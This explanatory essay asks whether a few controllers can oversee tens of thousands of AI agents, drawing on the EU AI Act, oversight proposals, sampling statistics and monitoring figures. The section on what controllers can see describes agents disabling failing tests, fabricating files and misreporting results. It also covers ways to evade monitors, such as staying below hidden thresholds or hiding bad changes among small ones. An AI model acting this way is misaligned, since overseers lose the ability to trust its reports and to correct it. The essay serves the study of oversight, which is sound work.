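# Can a Small Group of Controllers Oversee a Large Distributed AI System?

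## What it means for a few controllers to oversee a distributed AI system

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting without a person's approval of each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents similarly in its research, as AI systems with tools that let them run code, call other software and send messages to other agents. When many agents work in parallel and pass each other work or information, with no single place where all the decisions happen, they form a distributed AI system. Some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe would give a small group of controllers the final say over such a system. These controllers might be people, AI models or digital minds such as computer emulations of human brains, which do not yet exist. They would have the authority to set the system's goals, approve or veto its major decisions, or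 stop it.

At a hypothetical company, five people are responsible for 50,000 agents that write code, run experiments and assign work to each other. An agent that finds a bug may start three more to trace it, and those may start others, before any person has heard of the bug. If the five people divide the agents equally and work an eight-hour day, each agent gets a little under three seconds of attention a day. Fleets of roughly this size exist. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told a conference that on some days he manages "thousands, or tens of thousands" of agents, according to The Executive Brief's *Boris Cherny says he manages tens of thousands of Claude Code agents*. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the business writer Tom Davenport (2026) puts the limit for keeping a human in the loop at perhaps fewer than ten agents, though he gives no measurement to support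 that number, and he would outlaw large swarms altogether. Even without a precise limit, if five people can oversee 50,000 agents, they must do it by some means other than watching them.

### Three kinds of distributed system

The five controllers have one large advantage because their employer owns every agent. The owner chooses the models, writes their instructions, issues their passwords and can log everything they do, though the log may go unread. The five can also make changes without an outsider's agreement.

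A different arrangement uses an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a financial report. Agent A sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code to find trends in them, and Agent A writes the summary. None of the four could produce the analysis alone. The controller gives instructions to Agent A and receives the result from it. Dealing with only one agent is convenient but also dangerous, because if Agent C misreads a filing, the controller finds out only if Agent A notices and reports it.

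Current practice is already more elaborate than that. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes Intent, an open source program for running large teams of agents. Intent keeps the work's specification in a shared space that the agents can search and edit, and represents the work as a graph in which some tasks block others. The agents have specialist roles, as in a company, and some work in pairs in which one writes the specification and the other only criticises it. A big fleet may well contain many such teams.

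No one controls the whole of a market of AI agents. The agents have many owners and buy services from one another, and the overall result depends on prices and separate decisions, as in human financial markets. Five controllers appointed by one owner could direct only that owner's agents. To influence the rest, they would need authority over the market itself, such as the power to decide who may enter it and on what terms. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in large systems of agents, so many participants contribute to each outcome that accountability is hard to trace and "centralized oversight may not be possible". The safeguards they propose begin with the rules of the market.

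### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues care about markets and automated firms because they think artificial general intelligence may first appear there. They define it as a general-purpose AI system that can do any task humans routinely do. Most safety research treats it as a single model from a single developer, who can test the model and add safeguards before release. The "patchwork" hypothesis is that general ability comes instead from a network of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has general ability.

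The argument is largely economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also build software around an agent to improve it at one kind of work, which often makes it worse at others and so adds to the specialisation. Shared communication protocols then let the specialists find each other and pass work along, until the network can do things that no member can. This could happen gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at distributing tasks. It might also happen without an orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy each other's skills directly. The pace depends on how cheap it becomes to replace human labour with agents, and the network stays sparse while that is expensive.

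This change is awkward for would-be controllers because it can happen without anyone noticing. A company assembling a general intelligence from modules would presumably think about safeguards as it went, but a network that drifts into general ability has no designer whose job it was to appoint controllers. People may also be components of the network, supplying legal standing, an established relationship or physical labor while knowing little about the whole. The five could end up in that position themselves if their main contribution became the signature that lets the agents' work proceed.

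The hypothesis has no experimental support, and one of the arguments for it has weakened. When the paper appeared in December 2025, most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, so it described individual agents as limited and uneven in ability. Single agents have improved a great deal since. The argument from cost still holds, because it requires only a price difference between general and specialised agents. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than one large model, because a regulator can see, tax and slow down transactions between agents, which is hard to do with the reasoning inside a single model. If they are right, a distributed system would be easier to regulate even though five people would find it harder to command.

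### The powers of a controller

A controller may hold some powers over a system and lack others. The power to set goals is the widest, and it depends on every layer of delegation passing the goal on intact. The power to approve makes an action wait until the controller consents, while the power to veto lets it go ahead unless the controller objects. If a busy controller doesn't respond, the action is delayed under approval but goes ahead under a veto. Approval therefore requires the controller's attention for every decision, and a veto is only as useful as the controller's chance of spotting the decisions that deserve one.

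Anthropic has argued that manual approval of every agent action creates friction without necessarily improving safety, as The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its own operations support the claim about friction. Agents waiting for human input cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*.

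The two remaining powers are replacing agents and stopping the system. Controllers can swap one model for another, or withdraw an agent's permissions, while the rest of the work continues. Stopping the system requires the least understanding of it, but a mistaken stop may be expensive, and a late one cannot undo an irreversible action.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight in a way that divides this list. Control takes place before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. The paper takes its starting definition of control from the management literature, where it is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and all the powers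 above fit that definition. Oversight in that literature means watching what others do. The five are therefore overseeing the fleet if they read a weekly report on what it did, and controlling it if new code cannot go live until one of them signs.

The distinction between oversight and control matters because oversight alone prevents nothing. A program that alerts a person to unusual behaviour is a form of preventive oversight, but it works only if that person has some control over the system. Control can also be nominal. Manheim and Homewood describe processes in which a human ticks a box, although the designers never built the process to act on that human's judgement. Other processes, such as fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for anyone to intervene. Others are too poorly understood, and their example of this is close to the case of the five. When a language model changes the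 code of a complex system, real-time oversight of the changes is not meaningful, because even the developers often do not know what a change will do. They allow that tests or formal guarantees can cover some of this. They conclude that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that whoever deploys a system must give an argument that a particular method is sufficient for a particular risk. Having a human in the loop does not by itself show that the method is sufficient.

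### Four conditions of meaningful oversight

A small group with the last word must be able both to find out what the system is doing and to change it, two abilities that Manheim and Homewood distinguish. Meaningful oversight in this fuller sense has four conditions. The controllers must have the information that matters, understand it, and have the power to act before harm is done. They must also be independent, forming their own judgement of the system instead of taking it from the system or from people who benefit from it.

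The nearest published parallel is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mainly the reduction of risk. They hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions are met: there is an action that would avert the risk (causal power), the person knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), can carry the action out (self-control), and wants to do so (fitting intentions). They consider the first three together enough for moral responsibility, and so equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

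Epistemic access covers both information and understanding. It helps to separate the two for a distributed system because they have different remedies. More logs would give the five controllers more information but might well leave them understanding less. Causal power is roughly the power to act, and Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or making decisions that the workplace routinely ignores. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. They give the example of a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles and is so bored that they cannot keep their mind from wandering.

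An experiment suggests that power and knowledge are partly connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice about what happened felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result concerns what people felt, which may differ from what they knew, and overseeing one drone is very different from overseeing a fleet. But it gives some reason to doubt that a controller without real options will keep behaving like one who has them.

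Controllers need more than fitting intentions to be independent. If the five controllers are conscientious but everything they know about the fleet comes from summaries written by its own agents, they still cannot judge it independently. Their intentions may also change after appointment. Overseers are captured when they serve those they oversee, or an outside party, instead of those they answer to, and this can happen without anyone setting out to be corrupt. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out overseers with conflicting interests, though more satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

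All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one does not make up for failure in another. A controller with excellent information still cannot stop agents that finish in a minute if the stop order takes an hour to reach them. The later sections examine whether a few controllers can meet all four conditions at once.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law has a standard of its own for human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

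- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The article covers information, understanding and the power to act, but sets no time within which a stop must work. It barely addresses independence. The clause on automation bias protects the overseer's judgement from the machine's influence. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Neither provision deals with an overseer's loyalty to an employer.

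These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

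Even then, Article 14 might not apply to the five. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A fleet that writes code and runs experiments inside a company is probably not high-risk. The paper also finds two problems where the article does apply. First, the article assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, which is doubtful when agents start subagents and work at superhuman speed. Second, the developer must design and specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the organisation using the system to implement them. That organisation must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, which is a weaker requirement.

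Whether the five controllers count as overseeing the 50,000 agents will depend largely on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works in practice. The five could already pass a checklist, since they have a dashboard and a stop button. In a trial, testers would have to plant a fault among the agents and see whether any of the controllers found it.

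### Whom the controllers answer to

A group could meet all four conditions and still use its authority badly. Manheim and Homewood note that their requirements provide for meaningful oversight but not necessarily for accountability, which sometimes calls for a human who must answer for the result. The obvious candidate to hold the five controllers to account is the company that employs them. The company could then remove a controller for being careless, but also for stopping a profitable project.

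Outside scrutiny is one response. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how well people oversee Anthropic's agents. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, these tasks are oversight, and the evaluators would need further authority, their own or a government's, to change what they found. Whoever held that authority would also be a controller, and the question of whom controllers answer to would apply to them as well.

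## Who the controllers would be

The five controllers at the hypothetical company got their authority from their employer. In most published designs, authority comes instead from a government, a treaty or a specially chosen mind. The usual reasons for keeping the group small are that a small group can keep a secret, decide quickly and be held responsible by name, and that fewer insiders are in a position to steal the system or turn it against everyone else. But in a small group, a defector also has fewer colleagues to persuade or get past.

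### Committees of people

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, contains one of the most detailed descriptions of an oversight committee. In the story, an American company named OpenBrain automates its own AI research. By the autumn of 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model named Agent-4 do most of OpenBrain's work, and the company's safety researchers find signs that the model is working against them. After a whistleblower leaks their memo, the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee. Government officials and company leaders sit on the committee without being elected to it.

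The committee first has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and AI 2027 has two endings that depend on the vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, two members vote differently, so the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and people stay in charge. The vote is fictional, so it is evidence only of how AI 2027 imagines such a committee. It depicts a close decision made by tired people with inconclusive evidence and a Chinese rival two months behind.

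In the second ending, the committee grows to between ten and twenty members. Half are executives from OpenBrain and the competitors it has absorbed, and half are government officials, including the President. The committee now has the widest power a controller can have, because the full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules. Its formal orders outrank those of individual project leaders, whose orders outrank everyone else's. The Spec also forbids the AIs to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.

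The members also worry that one of them might plot with superintelligent help, so they let every member, with staff and AI assistants, read the logs of all conversations with the models except those of ordinary consumers. This protects the members from one another but does little for the public, since only the people who hold the power can read the logs. When a presidential candidate complains that the committee is unelected and that Congress should control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee also decides how much AI help each campaign may have, and settles on equal access, partly from principle and partly because somebody might blow the whistle.

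AI 2027 does not recommend this outcome. It presents the slowdown ending, including its concentration of power, as the likeliest way for humans to keep control from that starting point, and it endorses only some of the choices in that ending.

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a similar situation, in which the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under its direct control. She tries to design a less dangerous version of such a project, without taking a position on whether the government should create one.

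Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts near the top. She would model its appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The President names up to five members of that board, with no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The nuclear board can only give advice, which the Department of Energy may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI board binding authority, above all over whether to train a large model with more computing power than before and whether to use a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project.

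Each model would have to pass checkpoints before and after the main training run, before anyone uses it internally, and before it gains access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it, so the burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to continue. Under a two-thirds rule, the six votes that kept Agent-4 running in the scenario would not have been enough. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that the board can easily reverse, such as a change to the reporting rules. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model in time, and concludes that the project should expect to pause.

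Many more people would have the power to stop work than to let it proceed. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by going to one designated person, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have about an hour to justify the halt to the internal auditors and risk monitors, and news of a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. The President could also order a halt alone. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this arrangement, so longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

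Finding members for the board might be harder than designing it. Nuclear safety is an established profession, while AI experts disagree about what the risks are and even about who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. She would recruit members from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, partly because the project may have drafted most of the AI companies' staff by then.

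A board of five would also need a large staff to exercise its final authority. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, internal auditors check whether the project follows its own safety rules. A risk monitoring team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but doesn't manage those risks, so it has less reason to distort its estimates. A separate division tracks foreign AI programmes and plans for crises, including a coup by people inside the project. It is kept apart from the people building AGI, who might be tempted to exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the nearest analogy to the board's powers may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 employees.

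She tries to limit the board's power by confining it to technical safety. The board could stop a model, but it could not decide how the country uses one or what to offer China after a pause. She concedes that these decisions are hard to separate from safety, since fear of falling behind could change how much risk the members will tolerate. She also estimates that if AI researchers made the project's work 30 times faster, reviewing it could take 30 times as many hours, or more. To keep human review possible, she proposes a hard limit on how much the project may let AI accelerate its research, though the project would be under great pressure to raise that limit if its leaders believed they were in a race.

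### The case for more controllers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed almost the opposite of the committee it had described. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 2040* that even if AIs pursue the goals their makers intend, which would solve the technical problem of alignment, a political problem would remain. For some months, a tiny group or one person would command the world's only army of superintelligences. The AIs would present their commanders with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Torges (2026) shares this worry. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, he puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers, though he relies heavily on gut estimates.

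Under their recommendation, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and all AI research becomes public. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. Plan A deliberately gives up secrecy, which was one of the main reasons for having a small group, on the view that a secret project is more dangerous than a public one.

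According to *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the American and Chinese governments would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to make sure they did. The planners estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Many companies could develop AI, but the two governments would decide who got the hardware. The controllers would therefore be a small group with a narrow power. That power may be easier to inspect than the power to set an AI's goals, because chips are physical objects and most of them sit in enormous buildings.

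In Plan A, mutually assured compute destruction deters the governments from cheating, since each could wreck the other's computing capacity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes short of that. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AIs to keep learning on the job, and the governments disagree over whether the deal allows it. Two governments with equal standing cannot settle such a dispute by majority vote, as the Oversight Committee could.

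### AI nannies and human uploads

The controller could be an AI instead of a group of people. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny, a mildly superintelligent system that would watch the world and keep anyone from creating something more dangerous. In Alexey Turchin's description, the Nanny is as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. Turchin agrees with earlier critics, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, that controlling it would be nearly as hard as controlling any other superintelligence.

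In an undated working draft, Turchin looks for a weaker Nanny. He assumes that nobody can build a safe superintelligence that improves itself, and that only another AI could stop people from trying. He thinks alignment is hard largely because a weaker agent has to control a stronger and very different one, and that much of this difficulty goes away if the AI is a person. His preferred candidate is therefore an upload, a computer emulation of one human brain. It would have human values from the start and would understand what people mean by an instruction. It would also have trouble improving itself. Turchin expects an upload to be about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of messy code, far more than it could hold in its own working memory, and estimates that running it 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by roughly the logarithm of 1,000.

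In Turchin's proposal, the candidate would train for years in science, moral philosophy and AI safety, and would have to be selfless and content to exist as many copies that others regularly restart. Doctors would then end the person's biological life and scan the brain. After further tests, the upload would start work as the first and only AI, policing the world and perhaps curing ageing. Turchin compares the volunteer to an astronaut, and says the volunteer would get immortality, a form of global power, and eternal fame or hatred. He knows of no suitable person, and notes that anyone who looked ideal might be a psychopath, since a search for the most impressive candidate also selects for people who are best at pretending.

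He thinks one upload running as many fast copies might be enough, though he would prefer a council of different minds. He doubts that uploading will arrive in time, and thinks a secret government body such as the US National Security Agency is more likely to gain control first, with people using narrow AI tools. That would be another human committee, and he considers it less moral than the upload.

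Other writers give emulations a smaller role. Turchin reports that Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman suggested in 2011 that safety-minded researchers might be uploaded to solve the problems of AGI safety before AGI arrived, and that emulations might serve as safety monitors. Neither role would require anyone to rule the world through emulation. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers groups of copied emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. An employer could test one emulation's loyalty thoroughly and then copy it, so that a single set of tests covered thousands of workers. Shulman expects that such groups could help solve problems of global coordination but also increase the risk that someone overrides human values. The copies would also share any disloyalty that the tests had missed.

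All of these plans face the obvious objection that an upload would be as selfish as the rest of us. Turchin discusses many problems with his own plan. People abuse power and become corrupt. They have moods, sexual desires, cognitive biases and mental illnesses, and most would object to being switched off when the work was finished. An upload without a body or friends might go mad, or feel like a prisoner or a slave and rebel. Turchin also thinks that enslaving a person in a computer raises ethical problems. A slightly faulty copy might be disastrous because its values were only 90% human, and small changes to the emulation could unbalance it as a drug would.

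He replies that we know these failures well. Humans do not normally behave badly, and people have long experience of recognising when they do. An upload would not destroy the world the moment someone started it, so its makers could test it and fix its faults. Narrow AI systems around the upload would record its stream of thought, moderate its emotions, reward useful behaviour, watch for mental illness and prevent unauthorised copying.

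The first part of this reply is reasonable. People know more about human vices than about the goals of an artificial mind, and an upload that thinks at a human level is easier to judge than a superintelligence. But testing is weaker protection than it looks, because the most worrying human failing on the list is corruption by power, and a candidate under test has no power yet. The testers could stage a scene in which the upload seemed to rule the world, but an upload trained for the post might well guess that it was a test. The surrounding AI systems create a different problem, because whoever adjusts the controller's emotions and decides which behaviour to reward has more authority than the controller. The plan therefore still needs people to oversee the controller, and Turchin does not say who they would be.

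### Orders of authority already in use

AI developers already publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow, though no company has a global Nanny. These rules matter for a distributed system because every agent in it needs a way to rank the messages it receives.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, has five levels of authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them for different products and users. Next come instructions from developers, the businesses that build on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines, at the bottom, are defaults that context can change. Text that a model finds on a website or gets back from a tool has no authority by default. If a file contains an order to delete everything, the model should treat the order as information about the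 file.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, but the ranking is not strict. Operators cannot remove certain user protections, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. When principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic bases this on its legal responsibility for training and overseeing Claude, not on any claim to special wisdom. An employee who bypassed the official processes to retrain Claude would not have legitimate authority over it.

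Under the constitution, a Claude model that delegates work acts as an operator or user to its subagents, and it treats what they send back as information rather than instructions. Authority should therefore pass only down the chain of delegation. In the financial report example, Agent C could tell Agent A what the filings contain but could not give it orders.

Neither document names the people at the top. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, and the controllers are whoever can change the rules and approve the training, together with the boards and governments that can overrule them. Anthropic's reference to official processes is more useful here, since it at least separates the company's decision from an order by one of its executives. But an outsider or a model would need to know what the processes were to tell when someone had broken them. The documents also describe how models should behave,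 but a written ranking doesn't guarantee that the developers have succeeded in training models to follow it.

### Oversight through the rules of a market

An order of authority assumes that somebody is at the top. For agents that have many owners and trade with each other, Tomašev and colleagues would build most of the oversight into the market's rules. The market would be a controlled environment, connected to the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways.

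To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and any agent it created would be tied to the same owner. It would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and information it could use. A ledger would record its decisions. Each entry would carry a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody could alter an old entry unnoticed. An investigator could trace a harmful result back through a long chain of agents to the decision that caused it. Before taking on a high-stakes task, the agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that broke trust would quickly lose its reputation, and possibly its identity and its right to trade.

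Prices would regulate some behavior that five controllers cannot, because no controller would have to notice the problem or understand an agent's motives. If one agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates of existing entries, the other agents' searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents a fee for adding material, and set it higher the more the material resembled existing entries. An agent whose text was 95% redundant would pay a lot, while one with new, verifiable information would pay little.

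The approach has weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. Careful agents cost more to run, so reckless ones will undercut them unless buyers can tell them apart and will pay more for the careful ones. It may not yet be possible to estimate the risk of a complicated chain of actions well enough to price it. Agents may learn to exploit the incentives, or to collude without exchanging messages, as pricing algorithms can do by monitoring the market. Many of the safeguards have not been fully developed. The market also wouldn't help much with a fleet that belongs to one company and never trades outside it, unless the company set up something similar internally.

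The market also needs central authorities to keep the registry of identities, cancel an identity when necessary, and certify that agents are safe enough to enter. The design includes circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt trading when, for instance, transactions between agents suddenly multiply. People must choose the thresholds, investigate the cause and let trading resume. Authorised overseers must be able to shut down an agent along with all the work it has delegated to others, which requires a reliable record of where that work went. Tomašev and colleagues want trained human overseers from several independent bodies, with the authority to investigate and intervene, and they accept that automated systems may need some of the same powers because people would react too slowly.

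An agent that knows the threshold for a circuit breaker can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact trigger conditions from everyone who trades. Only a limited group would know the conditions and be able to change them. If powerful people or the agents themselves took control of the central bodies, they could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the tension between a decentralised market and its central overseers, and call for ways to keep the overseers accountable and incorruptible, but they do not supply a design.

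## How much the controllers can see

All the arrangements described so far depend on the controllers learning what the agents are doing. Suppose that one of the 50,000 agents at the hypothetical company cannot get its code to pass a test, so it switches the test off. The software around the agent logs the change. A monitor, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores the log entry and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Another agent condenses the day's work into a summary for the five controllers. They may well read that all tests pass, which is true because the disabled test no longer runs.

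### What disappears on the way up

A log contains only what its designers chose to record. An agent's commands are easy to record, but its reasons are harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that the reasoning an agent writes down may differ from what drove its action, and that agents sometimes misreport what their tools returned.

Logs can also fail to show which actions belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, but could not reliably tell which actions belonged to the same task. The five controllers could fix this inside their own company by giving each task a number. They would still miss decisions that people make in conversation, so an investigator might learn what an agent did but not who wanted it done.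 Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at Anthropic, work done in unlogged meetings and direct messages is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

The monitor then discards nearly everything in the log. However reliable it is, its designers have to decide in advance what counts as suspicious. If nobody thought of agents switching off tests, the monitor won't flag a log entry that shows an agent doing so.

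Summaries lose the most information, and agents usually write them. Mitchell and colleagues describe experiments in which agents hid failures from the people above them by giving unsupported results, using a different source when the right one was unavailable, or fabricating files. Information can also be lost without deception. In a team run by an orchestrator, an agent may fail to pass on something that another agent needed to know. Controllers can check some summaries against the raw logs, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but they can't recover anything that was never logged.

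### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Controllers can safely lose a lot of detail. The law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics (the study of control and communication), helps to show how much. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. The table shows three disturbances in a fleet of agents, three responses, and the outcome of each combination.

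| Disturbance | Undo the code change | Cancel the password | Block new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adds faulty code | Normal work | Faulty product | Faulty product |
| An agent leaks a password | Intruder | Normal work | Intruder |
| Agents start copies of themselves without limit | Runaway costs | Runaway costs | Normal work |

Controllers who have all three responses can always get back to normal work. With only the first two, they will sometimes fail to stop runaway costs, and with only the first, they will sometimes fail to stop intruders too. In general, suppose there are D disturbances and R responses, and no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, as in each column of the table. Some response must then deal with at least D/R of the disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. The controllers therefore cannot reduce the number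 of possible outcomes below D/R. To hold the system to one outcome, they need at least as many responses as disturbances.

The law does not require anyone to read every action, because the number of responses needed depends on how many kinds of disturbance there are. A million faulty code changes of the same kind need only one response. The responses can also be automatic, as long as people and software together have enough of them. The law doesn't constrain a stop button, which breaks the law's assumption by turning all three disturbances into the same outcome, an idle fleet. Controllers therefore need little understanding to stop the system, but they need more than a stop button if they want the work to continue.

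Controllers who have enough responses still need to know which one to use. If the five cannot tell a leaked password from faulty code, they may undo the code change while an intruder logs in with the password. Ashby similarly concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Reports to the controllers can therefore leave out almost everything, as long as they keep the differences that would change a decision.

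### What a random sample can find

The simplest way to check a fleet without reading everything is to read a random sample of its actions. Suppose 30,000 agents each take 100 consequential actions a day, such as changing shared code or sending a message outside the company, for a total of 3 million. Ten reviewers, each working eight hours and spending one minute per action, can read 4,800 of them, or 0.16%. If a monitor flags 1% of the actions, the reviewers have 30,000 to read, which is still more than six times what they can get through in a day.

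Suppose that one action in 10,000 is faulty, or 300 a day. A random sample of 4,800 actions contains 0.48 faulty ones on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>4,800</sup>, or about 38%, so on most days the reviewers find nothing wrong. The next table gives the same calculation for more common and rarer faults.

| Frequency of the fault | Faulty actions a day | Chance of finding one in a day | Chance in five days |
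|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 38% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 in 3 million | 1 | 0.16% | 0.8% |

Sampling is good at finding faults that keep happening. If a badly written instruction makes one action in 10,000 go wrong, the reviewers will probably find an example within a week, and one example may be enough to trace the cause. That delay is tolerable if each fault does little damage. But sampling is nearly useless for catching a single disastrous action. Even if such an action happened every day, the reviewers would need about 433 days to have a 50% chance of seeing one.

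These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half of them, the 38% falls to about 21%. Some faults are invisible in any single action. One agent might copy a customer list to a shared folder and another might later publish the folder, each for a good reason. A reviewer who saw the two actions separately could correctly approve both. Sampling whole tasks instead of actions would help, but a task takes much longer to read, so the sample would be smaller.

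One advantage of a random sample over a more sophisticated method is that agents cannot predict it. If an agent knew that reviewers read only the largest code changes, it could hide a bad change among small ones.

### Figures from inside Anthropic

The fleet in this example is about the size of a real one. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how much of its research AI had taken over and how well the company oversaw its agents. One reason to measure oversight is that agents now hand dozens of separate tasks to subagents, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

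In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most used internal platform alone, according to a Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Coverage, the share of agent actions that go through a monitor, was 100%. The monitors blocked about 0.002% of actions before they took effect. Yang's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* reports that this rate comes from an analysis of more than a billion agent decisions in August, of which the monitors stopped about one in 47,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, and Anthropic also tracks review latency, the delay before a review takes place.

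These numbers imply at least 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 5,000 a week. Even if all 50 weekly human reviews were of blocked decisions, people reviewed only about one block in 100. They reviewed roughly one in 4.5 million of all decisions, so almost all of the oversight was automatic.

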